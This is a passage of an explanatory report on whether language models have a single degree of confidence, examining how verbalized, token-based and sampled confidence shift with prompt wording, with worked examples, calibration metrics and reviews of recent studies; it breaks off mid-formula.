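# Prompt-dependent confidence in language models: noise, imprecise credence, or no credence

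## What does it mean for a language model to be 70 per cent confident?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. People who rely on the answers often want to know how sure the model is of them, for example to decide which ones to check. Researchers have several ways of getting a number for this, and the number depends a good deal on how they ask.

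Suppose someone asks the same model in three ways whether the Rio Grande is longer than the Danube. (The figures here are invented.) "How likely is it that the Rio Grande is longer than the Danube?" gets the reply 55 per cent. "Is the Rio Grande longer than the Danube? Answer, and say how confident you are" gets a yes, at 70 per cent. "True or false: the Rio Grande is longer than the Danube. Give the probability that your answer is right" gets "true", at 95 per cent. These prompts form a *prompt family*, a stated set of prompts that their author intends to ask about the same proposition. Taking either the middle figure, 70, or the average, 73, as the model's confidence assumes that the model has a single degree of confidence for the replies to report, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

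### Credence

Philosophers call such a degree of confidence in a proposition a *credence*, and usually write it as a number from 0 to 1. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out, credences ought to obey the rules of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim should have a credence of 0.3 in its negation. Credences also affect what a person would pay for a bet. A ticket that pays one dollar if the Rio Grande is the longer river is worth 70 cents to someone with a credence of 0.7, provided each extra cent matters equally to them and they do not mind risk.

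Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two camps that disagree about what sort of thing this number is. Mentalists hold that credences are real mental states which, together with desires, cause what a person does. Behaviourists treat a credence as a formal device that can be derived from a consistent pattern of choices, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the person. The difference matters more for language models than for people, because hardly anyone doubts that people have mental states.

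On either view, a credence attaches to a proposition, and rephrasing the question does not change the proposition. If the new wording adds no information, the credence should not change, though the reported confidence may well do so. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes between a belief, other people's attempts to elicit it, and the believer's own access to it. Any of the three can be less exact than the others.

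### Three measurements

The obvious way to find out a model's confidence is to ask. *Verbalized confidence* is the probability or level of confidence given in a model's output. In Keeling and Street's example, a researcher enters "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model returns "75%", and the researcher credits it with a credence of 0.75. The scale can also consist of words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prints a prompt that contains the model's earlier answer and ten labelled classes of confidence, in which "Very good chance" stands for 0.7 to 0.8 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1. The method is appealing partly because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out, so outsiders have to work with the text.

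Where a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can use them to compute a score for an answer, called *token confidence*. In the simplest case, the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and the score is the probability of "True". For longer answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that an answer doesn't score low merely because it is long. If a model gives "David" a probability of 0.9 and then "Fincher" 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the geometric mean is its square root, about 0.85. These probabilities are conditional on all the text before the answer, which can affect the score greatly. In Kim and Kang's tests of five open models, identical answers scored 0.149 on average after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

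The *sampled frequency* method estimates confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. The model doesn't have to state a number, and the researcher doesn't need access to its probabilities. Keeling and Street explain that if the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, one would infer a confidence of about 95 per cent in that answer. If it answers "David Fincher" in 40 trials, "Sofia Coppola" in 35 and "Quentin Tarantino" in 25, one would infer about 40 per cent.

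Published scores often mix these methods, and two studies that both report "token probability" may have measured different things. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term for a weighted average over the ten digits that could follow "0." in the model's *stated* confidence, with each digit counted as the midpoint of its bin. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to the digit 7 and 0.4 to the digit 8 therefore scores 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79. This score is the model's verbalized confidence with the randomness of sampling averaged out, and it has little to do with the probability of the answer's own tokens.

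### Scales and scores

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing shifts. The step from 55 to 70 per cent is 15 points and the step from 70 to 95 is 25, but the corresponding odds are roughly 1.2 to 1, 2.3 to 1 and 19 to 1. In *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the three values are 0.20, 0.85 and 2.94, so the upper step is more than three times the lower one. Adding shifts in log odds never takes the probability outside the range from 0 to 1. A wording that adds 1 to the log odds moves 50 per cent to 73, but 95 per cent only to 98. The choice of scale also affects averages. Averaging the three invented replies in log odds and converting back gives 79 per cent, while averaging the percentages directly gives 73.

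Researchers evaluate confidence scores by comparing them with the correctness of the answers over many questions. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right. The gap is 0.1 in the upper bin and zero in the lower, so the ECE is 0.05. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In this example it is about 0.62, if ties count as half.

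Kim and Kang stress that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas ECE depends on their values as probabilities. If every 0.9 in the example were replaced by 0.3 and every 0.6 by 0.2, AUROC would not change, but ECE would rise to 0.45. Conversely, a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5.

Both scores compare outputs with the world, so neither shows whether there is a credence behind the number. A system could do well on both by copying how well-calibrated people talk. Keeling and Street quote researchers who make this point about calibration.

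### Three readings of the spread

On the *single-credence reading* of the replies 55, 70 and 95, the model has one degree of belief in the claim about the rivers, and each prompt measures it with error. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 and a stated probability as a draw from a distribution whose average is z. A further parameter sets how tightly the draws cluster. If z is 0.7 and the clustering parameter is 20, for example, reports scatter around 70 per cent with a standard deviation of ten points. Replies of 55 and 70 would then be unremarkable, and 95 would be somewhat surprising.

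If that picture is right, error should average out as replies accumulate, provided the replies come from differently worded prompts. Repeating one prompt a thousand times averages out the random variation from sampling but not the effect of that prompt's wording. Averaging over wordings works only if they err in different directions. A *prompt bias* is a shift that a prompt causes in the same direction across many questions. If most prompts in the family share this bias, it survives averaging, and someone has to estimate and subtract it. The picture also implies that a value of z inferred from some of the replies should predict the others.

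The *imprecise reading* is that a set of probabilities describes the model's state better than any single probability. The spread is then part of what is being measured. More samples and more prompts should locate the ends of the range more precisely without shrinking it, and new wordings of the question about the rivers should keep producing answers between roughly 55 and 95. If the same model were asked about a fair coin in as many wordings, its answers might barely vary.

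On the *no-credence reading*, the replies do not come from a shared underlying belief. Each depends on the wording of its prompt, much as a person with no view on the two rivers might say whatever the form of the question suggests. A fourth prompt could as easily draw 20 as 80, and the first three replies would not help predict which. Smolin and Wilder make this testable. If a model's behaviour is inconsistent, reconstructing its remaining answers from one inferred number should fail. They caution that, with enough mathematical freedom, a single real number can encode any behaviour, so success is informative only under restrictions, such as requiring that a higher z never makes the model less likely to act as if the claim were true.

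Three replies to one question are consistent with all of these readings. Distinguishing the readings requires testing many claims and many wordings. It also requires being clear about what "a set of probabilities" means, because the phrase has two senses and only one applies to the imprecise reading.

### Unmeasured or indeterminate

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A credence of 1/3 that the next ball drawn is red seems right, but the evidence allows anything from 0 to 2/3 for black. An *imprecise credence* represents such a state of belief by a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions used together. The smallest and largest values that the set gives to a proposition are its *lower and upper probability*, here 0 and 2/3 for black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise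 opinion. It also warns that the interval between the lower and upper probability is only a summary of the set. Every member of this committee agrees that black and yellow together have probability 2/3, but that cannot be inferred from the separate intervals for black and yellow.

The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two uses of such sets. In the first, which he calls the "black box" construal, the believer has exactly one probability, and the set lists the values it might have, because outsiders, and perhaps the believer too, have only narrowed it down. In the second, the set itself is the believer's credence. The believer treats several probabilities as permissible for making decisions and has not ruled any of them out, possibly after very clear reflection, because the evidence does not warrant a choice. Levi calls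 the first kind of credence, which is unmeasured or unstated, "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate".

The terminology can mislead, because most later writers use "imprecise" for the whole field, as the encyclopedia entry does. Levi's "imprecise" probability belongs to this report's single-credence reading. The imprecise reading attributes to a model what Levi calls *indeterminate credence*, a state in which no single number is the degree of belief. A researcher who says that a model's confidence lies "between 0.55 and 0.95" could mean either.

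An indeterminate credence can permit choices that a single unmeasured credence rules out for someone who maximises expected value. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, gives an example with two bets, offered separately. The first wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The second loses $45 if the hypothesis is true and wins $55 if it is false. Declining pays nothing. For someone with a single credence x in the hypothesis, the first bet has an expected value of 100x − 45 dollars and the second 55 − 100x. Declining is strictly better than the first bet only if x is below 0.45, and strictly better than the second only if x is above 0.55. So if this person declines the first bet because it looks worse than nothing, they must accept the second, whether or not their credence is known. On Levi's account, someone with an indeterminate credence that runs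 from 0 to 1 may rationally decline each bet when it is offered alone.

### Whether there is anything to measure

All this assumes that it makes sense to talk about a model's credence. Keeling and Street address this question most directly in a July 2024 paper that uses GPT-4 and the first Gemini models as examples. They defend three claims.

Keeling and Street argue that when scientists attribute a degree of confidence to a model, they generally mean it literally. On their account, the attributions cannot be shorthand for token probabilities, because scientists also ascribe confidence about things other than tokens, such as film directors. Nor are the attributions just labels for useful numbers extracted from a model, since many of the scientists say they want honest models, whose reports match their internal states, which presupposes that models have such states. This seems right for the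 work they cite, though perhaps less so for research with a more practical goal. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, describes a training method whose stated aim is to make the confidence level match the actual correctness of the answer, and that aim would make sense even if models had no credences at all.

Keeling and Street are more cautious about whether models have credences at all. They think it is at least plausible, but find the evidence inconclusive. The best argument they find is an inference to the best explanation. A model could hardly navigate a simulated environment and then describe it, for example, without internal degrees of confidence. But sensitivity to statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can tell true statements from false ones better than chance. This shows that the information is present,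 but not that it takes the form of a belief, let alone a belief with a degree. Smolin and Wilder's test of prediction across prompts provides a kind of evidence that Keeling and Street did not have in 2024.

The remaining claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may fail to track them. Verbalized confidence may fail to do so because the reported figure is sampled. *ConfTuner* explains that before a figure appears after "Confidence:", the model has assigned a probability to each number from 0 to 100, and the printed figure is one draw from that distribution. Suppose the distribution is 20 per cent on "60", 50 per cent on "70" and 30 per cent on "80". The model could then report any of the three, whatever its credence may be, and chance determines whether the report is correct, so a single sampled report cannot directly reveal a credence.

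That argument is sound, but it shows less than it may seem to. Human reports are noisy too, and Keeling and Street allow that the whole distribution of reports might reveal a credence indirectly. They worry, however, that the user shapes the distribution. The user can change the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the share of "70" from 50 to 66 per cent without changing the model. They think sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, usually 1, can answer this worry, but they still see no positive reason to believe that the resulting frequencies reflect a credence.

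Token confidence faces a different problem, because models assign token probabilities to words, whereas credences are in propositions. A model can affirm that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and we can add those probabilities, but nobody has a rule for combining 70 per cent on "Yes" with 12 per cent on "probably". Even with such a rule, "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can give different probabilities, and Keeling and Street see no principled way to say which question reveals the model's credence.

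## How far does confidence move when only the prompt changes, and does it lean one way?

Rewording a prompt can shift a model's token confidence by far more than a point or two, enough to make the model look far too unsure or far too sure of the same answers. Shifts that large need a theory to explain them. Stated confidence moves less, though some of the figures that make it look stable are weaker evidence than they seem.

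### The same answer after different prompts

Changing the prompt often changes the answer, which may itself change the confidence. Kim and Kang avoided this by fixing the answer. Each model first answered each question under a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They kept that answer, its stated probability and its label as right or wrong, then varied only the text before the answer. For each variation, they fed the answer back to the model token by token and recorded each token's probability.

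The five models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B date from 2024 or earlier, Ministral-3-8B from 2025 and Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. The questions come from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and four subjects of MMLU (a collection of exam questions). That gives 20 model-dataset pairs, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

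Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 after the bare question followed by "Answer:" to 0.732 after the original prompt, which multiplies the odds by about 16. With the bare question, the score was below the share of correct answers in 18 of the 20 pairs. With the original prompt, it was above that share in all 20. The average expected calibration error (ECE) hardly differed, at 0.309 and 0.308, because ECE counts a shortfall and an excess alike, so someone who looked only at ECE could conclude that the prompt made no difference.

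AUROC rose from 0.568, not far above guessing, to 0.757. This result is more telling because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order cannot raise it. If two right answers score 0.30 and 0.10 after one prompt, and two wrong answers score 0.20 and 0.05, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and AUROC is 0.75. It can reach 1 only if the right answer at 0.10 overtakes the wrong one at 0.20, so the new prompt has to raise some scores more than others. Kim and Kang found a rise in all 20 pairs. They also fitted the best order-preserving rescaling separately for each prompt, and the scores after the original prompt still predicted correctness better, with a mean squared error of 0.170 against 0.196.

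Kim and Kang tested which part of the prompt was responsible by scoring every answer after four versions of the user's text, each followed by either "Answer:" or "Guess:" at the start of the model's reply. The averages over the 20 pairs were as follows.

| User's text | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
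| Instruction to give only a short answer | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the change comes with the instruction to give only a short answer, even though that instruction doesn't mention confidence. After "Guess:", asking for a probability raises the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 and doesn't change AUROC. After "Answer:", it barely changes the mean and lowers AUROC by 0.033. The effect of one edit depends on what else is in the prompt, so Kim and Kang rightly decline to say what share of the total change each edit caused.

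The short-answer instruction probably has such a large effect because a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A chat model asked who directed *Fight Club* might begin with "David", but also with "The", "It" or "*Fight Club*". Its probability for "David" can then be low even if every one of those replies would go on to name Fincher. The instruction removes most of these alternatives, and because some questions invite a full sentence more than others, it would also change how the answers rank by confidence. Kim and Kang do not test this explanation. If it is right, much of the jump from 0.149 to 0.732 reflects how the model phrases its reply rather than its confidence in the answer.

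Answers also tend to score high after the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang obtained a second set of answers with the short-answer instruction, and these differed from the first set on about 60 per cent of questions. On those questions, the first answer scored 0.318 higher than the second after the prompt that had produced the first, and 0.121 lower after the short-answer instruction. This effect does not explain everything, because the second set of answers also ranked better after the confidence prompt (0.730) than after the bare question (0.573), although the confidence prompt had not produced them.

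The effect does not fade with size, at least up to 72 billion parameters. In three larger Qwen2.5 models and Ministral-3-14B, average AUROC rose by 0.20 to 0.30. In versions of the five main models without instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests), it rose in only 9 of 20 pairs. Instruction tuning may therefore create much of the effect, but the untuned models often did not follow the requested format, and for two of them fewer than a sixth of the questions were usable. The effect was also much smaller when the models chose among lettered options, averaging 0.043 in AUROC. The baseline prompt in that test already required a letter-only reply, so the baseline was already close to the second row of the table. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before they answer.

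### Stated confidence moves less

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a study of web search by language models whose revised version includes experiments from August 2026, tested whether verbalized confidence in more capable models depends on the wording of the request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 100 factual questions under two instructions, one to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with web search turned on.

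These correlations are high, but the two instructions are nearly identical. A correlation of 0.85 also leaves about 28 per cent of the variance in one set of scores unaccounted for by the other. Whether this is due to the wording is unclear without knowing how well two runs of the *same* wording agree, which Kale does not report.

Correlation is also unaffected by a shift that applies equally to all questions. Suppose a model assigns three claims 27, 62 and 88 per cent under one wording, and 50, 82 and 95 per cent under another. The second wording adds 1 to the log odds of each claim, which moves the first claim from probably false to as likely true as false. The correlation between the two sets of percentages is still 0.99, and between the log odds it is exactly 1. Kale reports correlations but not the mean confidence under each wording, so a constant shift remains possible.

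Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, use a measure that does register constant shifts. Their robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's confidence across prompts, averaged over questions. They applied it to ten ways of estimating confidence in 11 models, mostly from 2024, with between 7 and 123 billion parameters where the size is known. Verbalized confidence scored 0.986 when they varied the request for the answer across ten wordings, and 0.913 when they kept that request fixed and varied the request for the *confidence* across seven versions.

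Both numbers look close to perfect partly because the robustness score cannot fall below 0.5. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and even a model that returns 0 under half the prompts and 1 under the other half would score 0.5. A score of 0.913 means a typical standard deviation of nearly nine percentage points, about a sixth of the way from perfect consistency to the worst possible case. The invented replies of 55, 70 and 95 per cent about the Rio Grande would score 0.835.

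Other features of the measure also make the models look more robust. It compares only prompts that led to equivalent answers, so it leaves out cases where the wording changed the answer. On PopQA, a dataset of questions about obscure entities, this excluded 36 per cent of the prompts on average. A model that reported 95 per cent confidence in every answer would also score as perfectly robust. Verbalized confidence came close to this in these tests. Its ECE on PopQA was 0.61, and it generally hardly changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning.

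On some questions, confidence moves much more than the average. On one trivia question, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but its stated confidence was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. The question asks for the element with "an atomic weight of 22" and the symbol Ti. Titanium's atomic number is 22, but its atomic weight is about 48, so the conflict between the correct symbol and the wrong weight may have caused the split. By contrast, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave a confidence of 0.95 every time on a question about the name of the electrode where oxidation occurs.

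Xia and colleagues found token confidence more stable than Kim and Kang did, probably because the two studies used different prompts. Xia and colleagues computed it from the probabilities of the whole answer and got robustness scores of 0.94 or 0.95, which means a standard deviation of only five or six points. All ten of their wordings told the model to give only the answer, while Kim and Kang's largest jump came from adding that instruction to a prompt without it. Because the choice of prompts can make confidence look stable or unstable, a robustness score means little without the list of prompts.

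### Splitting the variation into parts

A single measure of spread cannot show whether prompts shift all claims together or each claim in its own way. For that, it helps to write the confidence from one run as a sum:

log odds = overall level + question effect + prompt effect + interaction + sampling error

The question effect is how far the model's confidence on a question, averaged over all the prompts, is above or below its overall average. The prompt effect, or "prompt bias", is how far its confidence under a prompt, averaged over all the questions, is above or below that same average. The interaction is the remaining difference specific to this question under this prompt. Sampling error is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

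Suppose a model gives 50 per cent to a claim about rivers and 73 per cent to a claim about chemistry under prompt A, but 88 and 73 per cent under prompt B. The log odds are 0 and 1 under A and 2 and 1 under B, with an overall average of 1. Each claim also averages 1 over the two prompts, so the question effects are zero. Prompt A averages 0.5 and prompt B 1.5, so the prompt effects are −0.5 and +0.5. With these effects alone, both claims would have log odds of 0.5 under A and 1.5 under B. Every actual value differs from this by 0.5, and these differences are the interaction. The prompt changes which claim the model rates as more likely, and averaging over the prompts removes the difference between the claims.

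Asking the model every question under every prompt, and repeating each combination several times, makes it possible to estimate all these parts. The scatter among repeats gives the sampling error. Averaging over repeats and questions gives the prompt effects, and averaging over repeats and prompts gives the question effects. The interaction is the variation left in the averages for each combination after accounting for the prompt effects, the question effects and the remaining sampling error. With only one run per combination, interaction and sampling error cannot be separated unless the score is calculated without a random draw, as token confidence for a fixed answer is. Two prompts provide only one difference between prompts, which is very little evidence of how much other prompts would vary.

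Let V stand for the variance of each part. The *share of variance due to questions* is then

V(question) / [V(question) + V(prompt) + V(interaction) + V(sampling)]

The closer the share is to 1, the more a single reply to a single prompt reflects which claim the model was asked about, rather than how and when it was asked. The correlation between two prompts leaves V(prompt) out of the denominator, because a constant shift does not affect a correlation. This assumes that the other variances are similar under both prompts. If the question variance is 0.86, the interaction 0.09, the sampling error 0.05 and the prompt variance 1, two prompts will typically show a correlation of 0.86, in the middle of Kale's range, but the share due to questions is only 0.43. If the prompt variance were zero, the correlation would be the same and the share would rise to 0.86.

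Sampling error and large prompt effects are both compatible with a single credence. Prompt effects are awkward in practice, but a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still measures weight. The interaction between prompt and claim is harder to accommodate. If it stays large however many prompts are added, the model's ordering of claims depends on the prompt, and a single number for each claim explains less of its confidence. Kim and Kang's rise in AUROC must be interaction, since token scores for fixed answers involve no sampling and a pure prompt effect would have preserved the order. However, they measured token confidence, where differences in phrasing may account for much of the interaction. A similar result for stated confidence would be stronger evidence against the single-credence reading.

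Models sometimes state a confidence of 0 or 100 per cent, which has infinite log odds. Researchers have to replace these figures with values such as 0.5 and 99.5 per cent, and the choice affects every variance in the formula. Reporting the split for more than one replacement value would show how much it depends on that choice.

### The negation test

Even the full experiment cannot reveal a bias that all its prompts share, because such a bias becomes part of the overall confidence level. Comparing confidence with accuracy is one way to look for it. The models in Kim and Kang's study stated an average confidence of 0.913 in their right answers and 0.813 in their wrong ones, which is too high for the wrong ones. But we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the reports exaggerate a more modest credence or accurately reflect a credence that is itself too high.

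Asking a model about both a claim and its denial can show whether its confidence leans one way, even if we don't know whether the claim is true. Suppose the model answers yes to the claim with confidence 0.7 and yes to the denial with confidence 0.5, for a sum of 1.2. If the model has a credence c in the claim, and its credences obey the rules of probability, its credence in the denial is 1 − c. The two reports are then c and 1 − c, each plus an error, so their sum is 1 plus both errors. If the errors average zero, the sum must average 1.

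A single pair of reports, such as 0.7 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation, does not establish a bias. If each report has an independent, zero-mean error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.14, and 1.2 is an unremarkable result. Over 400 such pairs, though, the average sum should lie within about 0.014 of 1 in 95 per cent of cases, so an average of 1.2 would rule out zero-mean error beyond reasonable doubt. The simplest alternative is a bias towards agreement that adds about 0.1 to each yes, which would put the credence behind 0.7 and 0.5 at about 0.6. Calculating in log odds gives about the same credence. The two reports become 0.85 and 0, half their sum (0.42) is the bias, and half their difference (also 0.42) corresponds to a credence of 60 per cent.

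The test cannot detect a bias that pushes every report towards the extremes, because turning 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.2 leaves the sum at 1. It can also miss a model that ignores the word "not". Such a model might give 0.7 to both a likely claim and its denial, and 0.3 to both an unlikely claim and its denial. The sums are then 1.4 and 0.6, which average 1 if the set of claims is balanced, so the individual sums need checking as well as the average. Each denial must also cover every case in which the claim is false. "The Rio Grande is shorter than the Danube" leaves out the case in which the two are equally long, which hardly matters for rivers but would matter for football scores.

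An average of 1.2 is also consistent with imprecise credence, so it does not by itself favour the single-credence reading with a bias added. If a model's credal set gives the claim anything from 0.5 to 0.7, the upper probability is 0.7 for the claim and 0.5 for its denial. A model that always reported the upper end would give the same 0.7 and 0.5. Separating the two explanations takes further evidence, such as whether the excess disappears for claims where the range should be narrow, like those about fair coins.

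One of Kim and Kang's experiments comes close to a negation test. They placed an answer of their own choosing after "Guess:" and had the model fill in the probability. On questions that a model had originally got wrong, its average confidence in its own wrong answer and in the correct reference answer differed by only 0.008. The wrong answers averaged 0.813, so two answers that in most cases cannot both be right received a total of around 1.6. Errors that average zero could not produce this result over more than nine thousand comparisons. Stated confidence was high for plausible answers, whether or not they were true, but answers taken from unrelated questions averaged only 0.183. One could object that putting an answer where the model's own guess would go is a kind of evidence that the model would give it. That question belongs with the cases in which wording carries information.

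### Directions in which prompts push

The negation test is best at finding *agreement*, the tendency to go along with whatever statement is in the prompt. Agreement is easy to confuse with deference to the user, but the two can shift confidence in opposite directions. Kim and Kang cite a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which a chat model was more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer attributed to the user. Kim and Kang's own experiment found a mild version of this effect without any attribution. On questions that a model got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model.

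The *words used for an answer* also affect stated confidence. TriviaQA lists several accepted names for each correct answer, so Kim and Kang could ask for confidence in the same correct answer under two names. Confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the dataset's main name than for the first alternative on its list, and 0.152 higher where the two differed. The gap ranged from 0.030 for Llama-3-8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the five models, so these results give no sign that the problem is disappearing in newer models. Under the alternative name, the correct answer received slightly *less* confidence than another model's wrong answer. The models also tended to use the main name in their own answers, which suggests that their stated confidence partly reflected familiarity.

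The familiarity of a word affects token confidence even more directly. A model that rarely begins a reply with "Correct" will give that token a low probability however likely it rates the claim to be, so a researcher who uses "Correct" and "Incorrect" as labels will get different scores from one who uses "Yes" and "No". *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described this bias, among others, in GPT-3, a 2020 model that tended to give answers that were common in its training data.

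The same study looked at prompts that contain a few solved examples before the real question. If three out of four examples have the answer "true", the model leans towards "true", which is called *majority* bias. If the last example has the answer "false", the model is pulled towards "false", which is called *recency* bias. Reordering the examples reveals the recency bias while keeping the majority bias constant. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so these results are best read as a list of biases to check for, not as estimates of how large they are now.

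*Option position* raises a similar problem in multiple-choice questions. A model may favour whichever option comes first, or it may favour the letter A, and distinguishing the two requires changing the order and the letters separately. Kim and Kang shuffled the options of SciQ so that a fixed preference for one position would not be mistaken for knowledge of the answers. The preference can still affect the score of any single question, and detecting it there requires asking the same question with the options in several orders.

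Prompts can also change the apparent stakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that described rewards for correct answers and for admitting ignorance, a penalty for errors, and principles of truthfulness and humility. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.104 under this prompt, compared with 0.172 in the comparison that relied on stated confidence alone. Rewards and principles contain no information about obscure facts, so the change in calibration is hard to attribute to new evidence. But ECE doesn't measure how far stated confidence moved, and some of the improvement may come from changed answers.

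Access to web search, by contrast, worsened calibration in Kale's tests. GPT-5's accuracy on questions about established facts rose from 75.5 to 90.7 per cent with search turned on, so higher confidence was justified. But its confidence rose by more than its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) increased from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE increased from 0.08 to 0.21. Confidence shifted in one direction across many questions, but search results change the evidence as well as the prompt, so only the rise in confidence beyond the rise in accuracy could count as bias.

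Xia and colleagues varied the *response scale* more thoroughly than the other features. They asked for confidence in seven ways, including on scales from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 per cent and from 0 to 10, with a list of 13 verbal expressions from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", and with the same expressions as lettered options. Changing the numerical scale, or replacing the word "probability" with "confidence", left the ranking of answers fairly stable. Switching to verbal expressions changed the ranking more, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered version. The larger models were steadier throughout.

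Part of the disagreement between scales comes from how researchers convert words into numbers. Xia and colleagues count "Almost Certain" as 0.95, so a model that reports 1 on the numerical scale scores at least 0.05 lower on the verbal one, even if its confidence hasn't changed. "Probably" and "Likely" both count as 0.7, and the next values up are 0.8 and 0.9, so a numerical 0.75 has no verbal equivalent. In the variance split, this 0.95 ceiling appears as a prompt effect for the whole verbal scale, plus an interaction because it lowers only the reports near the top.

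## Can averaging or bias correction recover a single credence?

If a model has one degree of belief and prompts distort it, a researcher could ask in many wordings and average the replies, or estimate how far a prompt shifts the replies and subtract it. Both methods often make a model's scores more useful, but the replies alone cannot determine the level of a credence. Each method needs a further assumption, and different assumptions lead to different credences.

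### Which average, over which prompts?

The three invented replies about the Rio Grande were 55, 70 and 95 per cent. Suppose a fourth wording gets 80. The mean of the four is 75 per cent, while averaging in log odds and converting back gives 79. If someone adds a fifth prompt that differs only by a comma from the one that got 95, and it also gets 95, the mean rises to 79 and the log-odds average to 84. The model hasn't changed, but the estimate of its credence has risen by four or five points because one question is counted twice.

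The choice between the two averages depends on what we assume about how prompts cause errors. Smolin and Wilder treat the credence as the average of the probabilities that the language model might report, so the ordinary mean is the natural estimate. If prompts instead add errors to the log odds, and those errors average zero, the log-odds average is better. The two averages differ most when a reply is extreme. If the 95 had been 99.9, the mean of the four replies would have risen by only one point, to 76, while the log-odds average would have risen to 91 and the median would have stayed at 75.

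*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain mean with two other rules. One gives more weight to paraphrases that the model represents internally in much the same way as the original question. The other takes the lowest probability that any paraphrase gives to an answer, which for the Rio Grande would be 55 per cent. The weighted rule limits the influence of paraphrases that differ in meaning from the original, but it makes double counting worse, since near-copies of the original get the largest weights. Treating near-copies as one prompt would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how similar two prompts must be to count as one.

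An average can also mix confidence in different answers. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes a version of prompt ensembling, which Zollo and Zemel formalised in 2025, in which the model answers the original question and each paraphrase separately. The ensemble's confidence is the mean token confidence of those answers. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia under three wordings and Sydney under three others, each time with a token confidence of 0.9. The mean is 0.9, although the model is evenly split between the two cities. To estimate a credence in one claim, researchers have to score the same answer under every wording.

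### Six paraphrases or six samples

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether a fixed number of sampled answers is more informative when spread over several paraphrases of the question. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and three older models, GPT-3.5 and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. For each question, they sampled six answers to one paraphrase, one answer to each of six paraphrases, or something in between. They measured how much the six answers differed in meaning and used that disagreement to predict whether an answer was correct.

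With GPT-3.5, taking one sample from each of six paraphrases gave a higher AUROC than taking six samples from one paraphrase. The scores were 0.849 versus 0.790 on TriviaQA and 0.696 versus 0.668 on Natural Questions. Even twelve samples from one paraphrase reached only 0.835 on TriviaQA.

Some simple statistics show why this would be expected if the aim is a stable average. For a given question, let W be the variance that comes from the wording and S the variance that comes from sampling. The average over k wordings, with n samples of each, has an error variance of

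W/k + S/(kn)

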